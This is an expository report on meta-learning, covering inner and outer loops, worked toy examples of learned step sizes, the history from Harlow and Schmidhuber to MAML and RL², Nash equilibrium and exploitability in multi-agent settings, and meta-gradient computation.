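# Discovering Learning Algorithms by Meta-Learning, from Single Learners to Populations of Interacting Agents

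## Learning a learning rule: the two nested loops

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a computer search designs part or all of the procedure by which another system learns. In most machine learning, a researcher writes that procedure by picking an equation for how experience should change the system, trying it, and revising it when it works poorly. Meta-learning automates the revision with an outer optimisation that runs many learners, measures how well each one does once it has learned, and keeps the changes that help. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the human work shifts from writing the algorithm to building the training environments and choosing the form of the learned part.

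Most of this research concerns one learner at a time. When several learners share an environment, each changes the conditions the others face, so a learning rule that works well for a single learner may stop working. The same few terms describe both cases.

A *learner* is a system with adjustable numbers inside it, its *parameters*. In a neural network these are the strengths of the connections. A *task* gives the learner something to learn from and a way of scoring the result. Where the task consists of examples with known answers, the score is usually a *loss*, which is high when the learner's answers are bad. The *gradient* is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and a *gradient step* moves the parameters a short way downhill:

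$$w_{\text{new}} = w - a\,\nabla L(w).$$

Here $w$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $a$ for the *step size*, or learning rate. Neural networks mostly learn by taking many such steps.

Reinforcement learning deals with tasks where nobody supplies the right answers. An *agent* observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a *reward*, which is just a number. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

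$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The standard model of the environment is a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. A good policy is one with a high expected return.

Beck and colleagues define a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function that maps the data gathered so far to a policy. Because the algorithm is a function, it can have parameters of its own, and a second optimisation can tune them.

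### The inner loop and the outer loop

The *inner loop* is the ordinary learning of one learner on one task. It starts from parameters $w_0$ and applies a *learning rule* (or update rule) $U$ over and over:

$$w_{k+1} = U_{\eta}(w_k, D_k), \qquad k = 0, \dots, N-1,$$

where $D_k$ is the latest batch of experience. The symbol $\eta$ stands for the *meta-parameters*, the numbers, or sometimes the code, that define the rule. They stay fixed while the learner learns. The *outer loop* changes $\eta$, more slowly, according to how well inner-loop learners do on tasks $T$ from a *meta-training distribution* $p(T)$. Its objective is

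$$\eta^{*} = \arg\max_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)}\, \mathbb{E}_{w_0}\big[\, P_T(w_N) \,\big].$$

$P_T(w_N)$ is the learner's performance on task $T$ after all $N$ updates, such as its expected return or the negative of its loss. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used an objective of this form, where performance is the expected return at the end of an agent's lifetime. For learning from examples, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the equivalent as one minimisation inside another. The inner minimisation fits the learner to a single task's training data, and the outer one reduces the loss on test data across all tasks.

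The outer loop scores the learner at $w_N$, after its $N$ updates, so a rule that starts badly but ends up ahead beats one that starts well and doesn't improve. In Beck and colleagues' objective, returns count only from episode $K$ of a learner's trial onwards. When $K$ is above zero, the search can favour risky exploration because mistakes in the early episodes don't lower the score, as they would if $K$ were zero.

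When the outer loop has finished, researchers freeze $\eta$ and run the inner loop alone on new tasks, a stage they call *meta-testing*. The purpose of meta-training is to make learning fast at this stage. Beck and colleagues imagine a robot cook that must adapt to each buyer's kitchen. Training it from scratch in every home would be slow and possibly dangerous. Meta-training it across many simulated kitchens takes far more data than training it in any one of them, but the manufacturer does it only once. Meta-training also makes the rule less general, because the outer loop fits it to the tasks used in training. A very small example shows how this happens.

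### One step size for two tasks

Let the learner have a single parameter $w$, which starts at 1, and let each task have the loss

$$L_h(w) = \tfrac{1}{2} h w^2.$$

The curvature $h$ sets how steep the valley is. Every task has its minimum at $w = 0$. The learner takes one gradient step, so $N = 1$, and the outer loop chooses only the step size, so $\eta$ is the single number $a$. The gradient is $hw$, so after the step $w_1 = 1 - ah$ and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}h(1-ah)^2$.

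The meta-training distribution has two equally likely tasks, $h=1$ and $h=3$. For $h=1$ alone the best step size would be 1, and for $h=3$ alone it would be 1/3; either would take its own loss to exactly zero. One shared value has to minimise the average

$$J(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2 + \tfrac{3}{2}(1-3a)^2\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1-a) + 9(1-3a) = 0$, hence $28a = 10$ and $a = 5/14$, about 0.357. The loss on $h=1$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.207, and on $h=3$ from 1.5 to about 0.008. The compromise is close to 1/3 because overshooting on the steep task adds so much loss. A step size of 1 would have raised that task's loss from 1.5 to 6.

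The *meta-gradient* is the derivative of the loss after learning with respect to $a$. Here it takes one line of calculus, but it is hard to compute when the learner is a network that takes thousands of steps. At $a = 5/14$, the meta-gradients of the two tasks are $-9/14$ and $+9/14$, so they cancel even though $a$ is not optimal for either task. Oh and colleagues met the same conflict on a larger scale. When their training environments needed different learning rates, the shared rule received contradictory meta-gradients and meta-training became unstable. To address this, they used a simple trial-and-error procedure to pick a learning rate for each environment during meta-training. A person still has to choose the learning rate for a new environment.

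On an unseen task with $h=10$, the rule gives $w_1 = 1 - 50/14$, about $-2.57$, and the loss rises from 5 to about 33. A second step would raise it to about 219. The rule, with $a = 5/14$, is the best one possible on the tasks that produced it, but it works only for curvatures below $2/a = 5.6$. Above that, each step ends further from the minimum than it started. The outer loop did not penalize this because no task in the meta-training distribution was that steep.

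Adding $h=10$ to the distribution repairs the failure, at a price. The best shared step size for the three tasks is 110/1028, about 0.107.

| Task | Loss before learning | After one step, $a = 5/14$ | After one step, $a \approx 0.107$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h=1$ | 0.5 | 0.207 | 0.399 |
| $h=3$ | 1.5 | 0.008 | 0.692 |
| $h=10$ | 5 | 33.06 | 0.025 |

The broader rule is safe on all three tasks but much slower on the original two. A learned rule reflects the assumptions of its meta-training distribution, and widening that distribution changes those assumptions but does not remove them.

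### What the outer loop can find

A step size is about the smallest part of a learner that an outer loop can search for. *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025), a doctoral thesis, surveys methods that search for more of the learner. The four cases relevant here are searches for a starting point, a setting, a whole update rule, and a network that learns by changing its activations.

The best-known method for learning a starting point is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). Its inner loop is ordinary gradient learning, and its outer loop chooses only $w_0$, so that one or a few gradient steps from there lead to good performance on any task in the distribution. In the toy example, this search would put $w_0$ at zero, where every task is already solved and nothing remains to learn. That example is extreme, but Kirsch notes that in practice such methods mostly reuse features the network already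 has and discover little new about how to learn.

A setting is a number, such as the step size or the discount factor, in a rule that a person has otherwise written. If the outer loop learns only settings, the search is small and the result is easy to read, but the outer loop can never find a rule outside the family that person designed.

Searching for a whole update rule removes much of that limit. Oh and colleagues used a neural network as the rule and called it the Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). Its inputs are the agent's rewards, the probability the agent gave to the action it took, and a vector of predictions the agent makes about each state. It outputs an adjustment to the action probabilities and a target for the prediction vector. The outer loop has to discover what is worth predicting, whereas in hand-written algorithms a person decides that the agent should predict future reward.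 Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) took the approach much further with DiscoRL, whose rule is again a network. The rule can also be a formula or a piece of program code, in which case the outer loop edits symbols.

The remaining possibility is a network whose weights stay fixed while it learns. RL² (2016) feeds a recurrent network (one with a memory that carries over between steps) the current state, its previous action and its previous reward. The memory persists across all the episodes of a trial, so what happens in one episode can change behaviour in the next. The outer loop trains the weights by standard reinforcement learning, and the inner loop changes only the memory. This inner loop is *in-context learning*, which large language models also do when a few worked examples in the prompt improve their answers. Not every network with a memory learns in context. Kirsch's test for the supervised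 case is whether the network's predictions improve as it receives more examples.

Beck and colleagues compare MAML and RL² on the point the toy example raised. RL² can approximate the best possible behaviour on its task distribution because the outer loop trains every part of it for that purpose, but it may do poorly on tasks outside that distribution. MAML's inner loop still uses ordinary gradient updates, which under some conditions can keep working on a task unlike any in the distribution.

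### How far a learned rule travels

Real rules are harder to interpret than the number 5/14, so researchers test what the rules assume by running them on unfamiliar tasks. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, did this for several learned components of reinforcement learning. One component replaces the part of a standard algorithm, PPO, that penalises large changes of policy. Versions that a language model wrote as code scored worst on the meta-training environments and best on the others. Goldie and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the language model started from PPO and changed little. They also tested a recurrent network that turns gradients into parameter updates, and judged it strong but overfit. The language model's alternative was nearly a copy of Adam, a common hand-designed optimiser, and it transferred better.

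That second comparison was not quite fair, because the code version used a learning rate tuned separately for each environment. Staying simple also doesn't always work. When the component had a dozen inputs and no memory, the language model's proposals failed badly but the network did not.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tests the effect of the meta-training distribution more directly. Gaspard trained a DiscoRL-type rule, which Gaspard calls a teacher, on sixteen artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks, and compared it with Disco103, a released DiscoRL rule meta-trained on 103 human-designed games. Fresh agents learning by Gaspard's rule did better than those learning by Disco103 on nine of the sixteen generated games, but worse on five of six human-designed tasks.

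Disco103 also had far more meta-training, which could explain its lead on the human-designed tasks. It explains the results on the generated games less easily, because a rule that was only undertrained should have been behind there too. Still, nine out of sixteen with two agents per game is weak evidence. Acrobot may be more informative, because an agent has to build up momentum for some time before it can reach its goal, whereas Gaspard's games give a reward at every step and end after 128 steps. On Acrobot, Gaspard's rule almost always failed after 500,000 steps of learning, and after 4 million it reached an average return of -227, against -97 for Disco103. Gaspard suggests that the generated games may have offered few examples where long-term reasoning was needed.

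A learned rule can still work on tasks unlike those it was meta-trained on. Oh and colleagues meta-trained LPG only on toy problems, mostly small grid worlds, and it then trained agents to non-trivial scores on Atari video games, which look nothing like grids. The team had designed the toy problems to include delayed rewards, noisy rewards and long gaps between an action and its result, and Atari games have these features too. It also helped that LPG does not take observations as input, so it could not come to depend on what a grid world looks like. These results suggest that transfer depends more on having similar learning problems than on having environments that look alike.

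### Two meanings of "multi-agent"

One kind of multi-agent cognitive system is a single learner made of many interacting units. *BADGER* (Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2019) proposed such a design and called the units *experts* to distinguish them from agents in an environment. The whole system has one score, so the outer objective applies to it unchanged.

The system may also consist of several separate learners that share a world, each with its own parameters and its own reward. Each learner's *co-players* are the other learners, whether partners or opponents. The usual model is a *stochastic game*, in which the next state and everyone's rewards depend on the actions of all the agents. With a single agent it reduces to a Markov decision process, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sets out, and with identical rewards it becomes a team problem. In general, each agent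 has its own expected return, which depends on every agent's policy. There is then no single number to maximise, so anyone running an outer loop over such a system has to decide what $P_T$ should be.

The inner loop has its own difficulty, *non-stationarity*. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) defines it as a change in an agent's expected return that occurs because other agents have updated their policies, while the agent's own policy and the rules of the game stay the same. For example, a player who always throws rock wins every round against an opponent who always throws scissors, but loses every round once the opponent learns to always throw paper. The usual convergence guarantees for reinforcement learning algorithms assume that this does not happen. In the toy example, non-stationarity would be like $h$ drifting from 3 to 10 while the learner was still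 taking its steps.

### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores 1, a loss -1 and a draw 0, the two players' payoffs always add up to zero, which makes the game *zero-sum*. A *strategy* is what reinforcement learning researchers call a policy, and a *mixed* strategy gives each action a probability. A *best reply* is a strategy that gets the highest payoff against the other players' strategies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

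In the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Against such a player, every reply wins, loses and draws equally often, so it earns zero on average. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, according to *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026). One can be found efficiently in two-player zero-sum games, but no efficient general method is known for games with more players or with payoffs that do not sum to zero.

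*Exploitability* is a measure of how far players are from equilibrium. Add up what each player could gain by switching to a best reply while the others stay put:

$$\sum_i \Big[ \max_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) \Big].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the full set of strategies, $\sigma_{-i}$ is everyone's except player $i$'s, and $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff. The sum is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If both players always throw rock, either could gain 1 by switching to paper, so the sum is 2. Some papers report this sum as NashConv, while others, including *StratFormer* (2026), halve it to get a per-player figure, so numbers from different papers may differ by a factor of two. The measure can also serve as a training signal. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) rescales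 it to between 0 and 1 and rewards a language model with one minus the result.

A single strategy also has an exploitability, which is the amount by which its worst possible opponent beats it. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,000-round matches and 43 programs, most of them old tournament entries. One program always throws rock, and its worst opponent beats it in all 1,000 rounds. Another plays 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors. The best reply to it is rock, which wins 60% of the time and loses 20%, so the program's exploitability is 0.4 per round, or 400 per match.

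Uniform random play has an exploitability of zero, but it also averages zero against the whole set of programs, because it takes no advantage of the one that always throws rock. The best tournament entry, Greenberg, finished about 288 points ahead per match on average by predicting its opponents' next moves. This required departing from the equilibrium, and Lanctot and colleagues argue that any player who does so runs some risk of becoming predictable in turn. They therefore score an agent on both its average return and its exploitability.

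## Early work on learning to learn, 1949 to 2017

*Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020) notes that researchers often credit the idea of "learning to learn" to the psychologist Harry Harlow, particularly the monkey experiments he published in 1949. Each problem used two different-looking objects, one covering a well with food in it and the other covering an empty well. The monkey chose an object and took any food under it. Harlow then hid the stage, placed the objects left and right at random, and let the monkey choose again. The food stayed under the same object throughout a problem. After a set number of trials, Harlow started a new problem with two unfamiliar objects.

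The monkeys worked through 344 of these problems. The first choice in each had to be a guess, but its result gave the monkey enough information to get every later choice right. On the first eight problems, the monkeys' second choice was right 52% of the time, which is about chance, and they improved gradually over the later trials of each problem. On the last 112 problems, their second choice was right more than 90% of the time.

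Because the objects changed with every problem, preferring a particular object could not have helped. The monkeys had learned something closer to a rule, which was to stay with an object that had food under it and otherwise switch. Solving one problem corresponds to the inner loop, and improving across problems corresponds to the outer loop. Harlow designed only the series of problems, and the monkeys already had the mechanisms for both kinds of learning. The experiment showed that the monkeys had come to learn faster, but it could not show what had changed in their brains.

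### Evolution applied to itself

*Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) traces the idea in machine learning to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1987. His diploma thesis that year, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, argued that no small set of algorithms could capture learning, so a system should treat every problem as at least two, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. He saw no reason to stop at one level of improvement.

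The thesis took two approaches. The first built on genetic programming, which keeps a population of programs, makes altered copies of them and retains those that score best. A person normally writes the procedure that alters the programs. According to *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020), the thesis also applied genetic programming to that procedure, then to the procedure that altered it, and so on through meta-, meta-meta- and meta-meta-meta-levels. The second approach used a small programming language that could refer to and extend itself, under pressure to increase a payoff.

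Schmidhuber still had to write the initial language and the measure of success by hand, and the tests were very small. In the thesis's abstract, he mentions "a few empirical results" from the self-extending language, concedes that they contain no concrete case of self-reference, and blames machines that were far too weak. Each added level would multiply the computation required. If judging a procedure at any level takes a thousand trials of the level below, one judgement at the meta-meta-meta-level takes a billion program runs.

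### A formula with adjustable coefficients

Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier picked a much narrower target. Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which computes the gradient by passing errors backwards through the layers. *Meta-Learning* (2018) traces their motive to a feeling that brains are unlikely to work this way. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1990), in *Learning a synaptic learning rule*, proposed to search for a rule that brains could plausibly use. They treated the change in a connection's strength as a function with adjustable coefficients, let it depend only on information available at that connection, and used the same function in many neurons. A toy version might be

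$$\Delta w = \eta_1\, x y + \eta_2\, x e,$$

where $x$ is the activity of the sending neuron, $y$ that of the receiving neuron, and $e$ an error signal at the receiving neuron. If only $\eta_1$ is positive, connections strengthen between neurons that are active together, which is Hebb's rule. If only $\eta_2$ is positive, the formula becomes the delta rule, a standard method for networks with a single layer. The outer loop looks for good values of the coefficients, and the 1990 proposal considered both gradient descent and genetic algorithms for the job. Sharing one formula keeps the search small however large the network grows.

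Because a person chooses the form of the function, no search over $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ can find a rule that needs a third term. In a related experiment at about the same time, David Chalmers, now better known as a philosopher, used evolution to search for learning rules for single-layer networks. The search found several successful rules, including the delta rule. This was good evidence that the search worked, though engineers already knew the delta rule. In 2000, Runarsson and Jonsson replaced the formula with a neural network, as the Learned Policy Gradient also did twenty years later.

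### Networks that rewrite their own weights

Schmidhuber's next designs put far fewer limits on what the search could find. In 1991 he described a slow network that learns by gradient descent to set the weights of a separate fast network. From 1992 his designs combined the two into a single network. *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993) described a recurrent network that could read and change every one of its own weights while running.

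Each connection has an address, written in binary. The network has special outputs that select an address to read, and a special input then carries the value of that weight. Another set of outputs, $m(t)$, selects an address to change, and one more output, $\delta(t)$, sets the size of the change:

$$w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \delta(t)\; g\big(\lVert \text{adr}(w_{ij}) - m(t) \rVert^2\big).$$

The function $g$ is close to 1 when the selected address matches the connection's own and close to 0 otherwise, so the network can change one weight and leave the rest alone. Other inputs give the network its errors. In principle, it can therefore compute any weight change from its errors and current weights, including changes to the weights that control how it changes weights.

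The outer loop remained hand-designed. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts the network's weights at the start of each training sequence, and the network makes all later weight changes itself. Because $g$ is smooth, the whole process has a gradient, but computing it requires tracking how every weight depends on every initial weight. A network with only 1,000 connections needs a million such derivatives, and updating them takes on the order of ten million operations per time step. Schmidhuber also expected many local minima, points where gradient descent gets stuck. The 1993 paper presented the design as a thought experiment and reported no tests.

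Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, called self-modifying networks perhaps the most general approach to meta-learning, but said that this generality makes the rules very hard to train. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Self-Referential Meta Learning*, later had one solve bandit problems (choices among options with unknown payoffs) and classic control tasks. They used no explicit outer optimiser and gave more computing time to the versions that performed better.

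### A definition, and who was first

Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt's 1998 collection *Learning to Learn* defined the subject more clearly and provided some early theory and working methods. *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2024) credits it with giving the field a solid foundation. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) gives the definition that a learner meta-learns if it improves at each new task more rapidly, on average, than it did at past ones. Harlow's monkeys easily meet this definition, which concerns only performance and doesn't specify what has to change inside the learner.

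Schmidhuber defines metalearning more strictly. In his view, "true metalearning" starts from a learning algorithm written in a universal programming language, such as the weights of a recurrent network, whose instructions can modify the algorithm's code in any computable way. This definition excludes tuning a hyperparameter or reusing what a network learned from one set of images to learn another faster.

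Credit for training such systems by gradient descent is also in dispute. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* dates the first proposals to 1991 and treats the 2001 work of Hochreiter, Younger and their colleagues as an extension. *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* credits the proposal to the 2001 work, while also citing Schmidhuber's 1991 work. Schmidhuber dates the first metalearning networks of this kind to 1992. In 1990, Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier had already named gradient descent as a way to fit their rule. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because gradient descent adjusted the coefficients of a formula in 1990, a network that programs another network in 1991, and a network that programs itself in 1992. The 2001 work showed that a recurrent network could learn a useful learning algorithm this way.

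### Slow weights and fast activations

Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell dropped the idea that a network must change its weights in order to learn. In their 2001 set-up a recurrent network receives an input $x_t$ at each step and has to predict the matching output $y_t$. It also receives $y_{t-1}$, the correct answer for the step before:

$$h_t = F_{\eta}(h_{t-1}, x_t, y_{t-1}), \qquad \hat y_t = G_{\eta}(h_t).$$

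Here $h_t$ is the pattern of activity that serves as the network's memory, $\hat y_t$ is its prediction, and the meta-parameters $\eta$ are its weights. The delay is essential because the network could copy the answer if $y_t$ arrived together with $x_t$. The answers must still arrive eventually, since the network cannot work out from the inputs alone which function it has to learn.

Backpropagation adjusts $\eta$ slowly over many sequences, each from a different function in one family. Even if the weights are then frozen, the network's predictions on a new function improve as it sees more examples, because its memory accumulates information from them. Cotter and Conwell had shown in 1990 that networks with fixed weights could behave like this. The 2001 work used long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers, and trained it to learn any quadratic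 function of two variables from a given set.

The network needed about 30 examples, far fewer than ordinary backpropagation needs. Six coefficients determine each function in the family, so someone who knew the family could solve for them exactly from six well-chosen examples without noise. The network, which had to discover the family during training, used about five times as many. Hochreiter and colleagues chose the architecture, the family of functions and the outer training method, but everything the network did with its examples was learned. The learned procedure was for that family of functions, and only for tasks where someone supplies the right answers.

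### A network in place of the optimiser

By 2016 networks were much larger, and most researchers trained them with hand-designed refinements of gradient descent such as Adam. Andrychowicz and colleagues kept the gradient and replaced the refinements with an LSTM:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k + g_k, \qquad (g_k,\, h_{k+1}) = m_{\eta}\big(\nabla L(w_k),\, h_k\big).$$

The LSTM $m_{\eta}$ reads the gradient and its own memory $h_k$, and outputs the change $g_k$ to the parameters $w_k$. Plain gradient descent is the special case $g_k = -a\nabla L(w_k)$. The argument for learning the update rule drew on the "no free lunch" theorems of 1997, which show that no algorithm beats random search when averaged over all combinatorial optimisation problems. An optimiser can therefore only improve by specialising in some class of problems, and a learned optimiser can do this by training on examples from that class.

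Andrychowicz and colleagues ran a tiny LSTM, with two layers of 20 units, separately on every parameter, because one that read tens of thousands of gradients at once would be enormous. All the copies share the same $\eta$, but each has its own memory. In the outer loop, they used Adam to minimise the sum of the losses along the whole run, because the final loss alone gives little to learn from on the way. They also avoided computing second derivatives by ignoring how each gradient depends on the optimiser's earlier steps.

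The main test was to train a network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and about 16,000 parameters, to recognise handwritten digits. The learned optimiser clearly beat Adam and three other standard methods, each with a tuned learning rate, over runs of 100 steps, and it stayed ahead when the runs were extended to 200. It also worked on networks with 40 hidden units or two hidden layers. It did not generalise when the activation function, the formula that turns a unit's input into its output, was changed from the sigmoid to the now common ReLU, although a person would hardly expect that change to need a new optimiser.

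Other tests used larger problems. An optimiser trained to restyle small images, a problem with 12,288 adjustable numbers, also worked on images with 49,152 and on a new style. One shared rule was not enough for a network that classified colour photographs, so the team had to train separate LSTMs for two types of layer. All the runs were short. A hundred steps on the digit task, at 128 images a step, covers about a fifth of the standard training set, and doing well over so few steps is weak evidence about training that lasts for many thousands.

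### Reinforcement learning inside a recurrent network

In November 2016 two groups, one at Berkeley and OpenAI and the other at DeepMind, applied the 2001 design to reinforcement learning. Both fed the network its previous action and reward instead of the correct answers. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained the weights with TRPO, a hand-designed reinforcement learning algorithm. Training determined how the network explored and how it used what it found. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this scheme needs no separate instruction to explore, because the score covers several episodes of the same task, and finding out how the task works in early episodes helps the network score higher in later ones.

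Bandit problems test this in its simplest form. The agent faces a row of levers, or *arms*, and each pays 1 with its own fixed, unknown probability. Pulling an arm that looks bad may reveal that it is good, but it may also waste a turn. Statisticians have strong methods for these problems. The Gittins index is the optimal solution for one version, though Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. UCB1 picks the arm with the highest plausible payoff given the evidence. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 new problems.

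| Arms | Pulls | Random | Gittins index | UCB1 | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 457.6 | 438.9 |

The learned algorithm performed about as well as hand-designed methods on shorter problems, but much worse with 50 arms and 500 pulls. Duan and colleagues then trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins index directly, and it matched the index's performance. The network could therefore represent a good enough algorithm, but TRPO had failed to find it. Results were similar on random decision processes with ten states and five actions. RL² scored 156.2 over ten episodes, against 150.2 for the best hand-designed method, but over a hundred episodes it scored 1,913.7 against 1,973.9.

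They also tried a task closer to most researchers' interests, finding a target in a small maze from camera images. Training allowed two episodes per maze. Successful paths averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The agent was therefore using what it remembered, although it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. When the team allowed more episodes, paths lengthened slightly to about 43 steps. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the random initial weights.

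Wang and colleagues were more interested in what kind of algorithm training produces. Their bandit learner was an LSTM with 48 units, and on two unrelated arms it beat UCB and another standard method, Thompson sampling, but not the Gittins index. They then trained it on pairs of arms whose payoff probabilities summed to one, so each pull gave information about both arms. It learned to use this relationship, but did worse than before on unrelated arms.

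Another of their tasks had eleven arms and only five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which arm paid 5. Trying the first ten arms one by one until one pays 5, then staying with it, earns 11 on average. Pulling the eleventh arm first and then the arm it identifies earns 20.55 on average, and the trained network did this. Thompson sampling and UCB cannot use this strategy because they have no way to represent one arm's payoff as information about the others.

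In another experiment, the payoff probabilities changed during an episode, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. With its weights frozen, the network behaved as though it had raised its learning rate when changes came quickly, and it beat a standard learning rule with the best single fixed rate. Changing payoffs are a mild form of the non-stationarity that co-players cause, but these payoffs changed regardless of what the agent did.

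Wang and colleagues also rebuilt Harlow's experiment. Their agent saw a simulated screen, turned its gaze to one of two unfamiliar photographs, and received a reward of 1 or -1. The same pair appeared for up to ten trials, with left and right shuffled. Successful agents chose correctly from the second trial onwards, even with photographs that were not used in training. But only 43% of training runs reached that level with the best settings, and only 26% did with a simpler network. The team measured these rates at episode 100,000, whereas the monkeys had needed a few hundred problems to learn the task. The comparison is unfair to the network in one respect, because the monkeys could already see and reach for things before the experiment.

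The same work suggested that brains might learn in this way, with slow changes in connections producing a circuit that learns quickly through its activity. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes later evidence from a task in which the rewarded choice keeps reversing. Improvement across sessions depended on changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while learning within a session depended on that region's ongoing activity.

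### MAML keeps gradient descent

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, went the other way with MAML, which searches only for a starting point. With one inner step, the objective is

$$w_0^{*} = \arg\min_{w_0}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[ L_T\big(w_0 - a \nabla L_T(w_0)\big) \Big].$$

This differs from training one network on all the tasks at once, which would minimise the average of $L_T(w_0)$. Take two tasks with a single parameter, $L_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ and $L_2 = \tfrac{3}{2}(w-4)^2$, and a step size of 0.3. Joint training converges to $w = 3$, where the average loss is 3, and one gradient step on each task reduces it to 1.11. MAML chooses $w \approx 0.23$ as its starting point, where the average loss is about 10.7, but one step reduces it to 0.11. A step on the steeper second task covers 90% of the distance to its minimum from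 any starting point, while a step on the first covers only 30%, so starting near the first task's minimum gives a lower average loss after one step.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine applied MAML to classifying images from a few examples and to reinforcement learning. People still chose the update formula, the step size and the number of steps. In theory, this need not restrict the method much. *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* mentions universality guarantees for gradient-based methods of this kind, which mean roughly that a large enough network could represent any learning procedure through its starting weights. In practice, as Kirsch observed, such methods mostly reuse features. MAML counts as meta-learning under Thrun and Pratt's definition whenever it speeds up learning on new tasks, but not under Schmidhuber's, because its learning rule never changes.

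## How the outer loop searches for a learning rule

To improve a learning rule, the outer loop must determine how changing the meta-parameters would affect a learner many updates later. MAML does this by differentiating through the learner's own updates. Other searches train many learners under slightly different rules and compare the results, or write the rule as code and test edited versions. Training a network to learn in context also uses differentiation, but the learning procedure forms inside the network without anyone specifying its form.

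### Differentiating through the learner's updates

The search starts with the current meta-parameters $\eta$, a fresh learner $w_0$ and a task. It runs $N$ updates of the form $w_{k+1} = U_\eta(w_k, D_k)$ and scores the result. The meta-parameters affect $w_{k+1}$ directly, because they define the rule at that update, and indirectly, because they have already affected $w_k$. With the data held fixed, the chain rule adds the two effects:

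$$\frac{dw_{k+1}}{d\eta} = J_k\,\frac{dw_k}{d\eta} + B_k, \qquad J_k = \frac{\partial U_\eta}{\partial w}\Big|_{w_k}, \quad B_k = \frac{\partial U_\eta}{\partial \eta}\Big|_{w_k}.$$

The matrix $J_k$ is a *Jacobian*. It describes how a small change in the learner before update $k$ alters the learner after it. The starting point $w_0$ does not depend on $\eta$, so substituting the formula into itself gives the meta-gradient:

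$$\frac{dP(w_N)}{d\eta} = \nabla P(w_N)^{\top} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \big(J_{N-1} J_{N-2} \cdots J_{k+1}\big)\, B_k.$$

In each term, $B_k$ is the immediate effect of changing the rule at update $k$, and the product of Jacobians carries that effect through the later updates to the end of the run. The outer loop takes a small step in $\eta$ along the resulting gradient, then starts again with a new learner.

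A program can compute the meta-gradient forwards by updating $dw_k/d\eta$ as the learner trains, which adds little computation when there are only one or two meta-parameters. For a rule with thousands of meta-parameters, the program has to work backwards from the final score, which normally requires the learner's parameters from every update. Both methods need at least one training run per meta-gradient, and a search may need thousands of meta-gradients.

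The product of Jacobians causes most of the trouble. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, work it out for a learned step size $a$, where $J_k = I - aH_k$ and $H_k$ is the matrix of curvatures at update $k$. In the one-parameter example from the start of the report, this is just $1 - ah$, and the derivative of the final loss is

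$$\frac{dL(w_N)}{da} = -N h^2 (1-ah)^{2N-1}.$$

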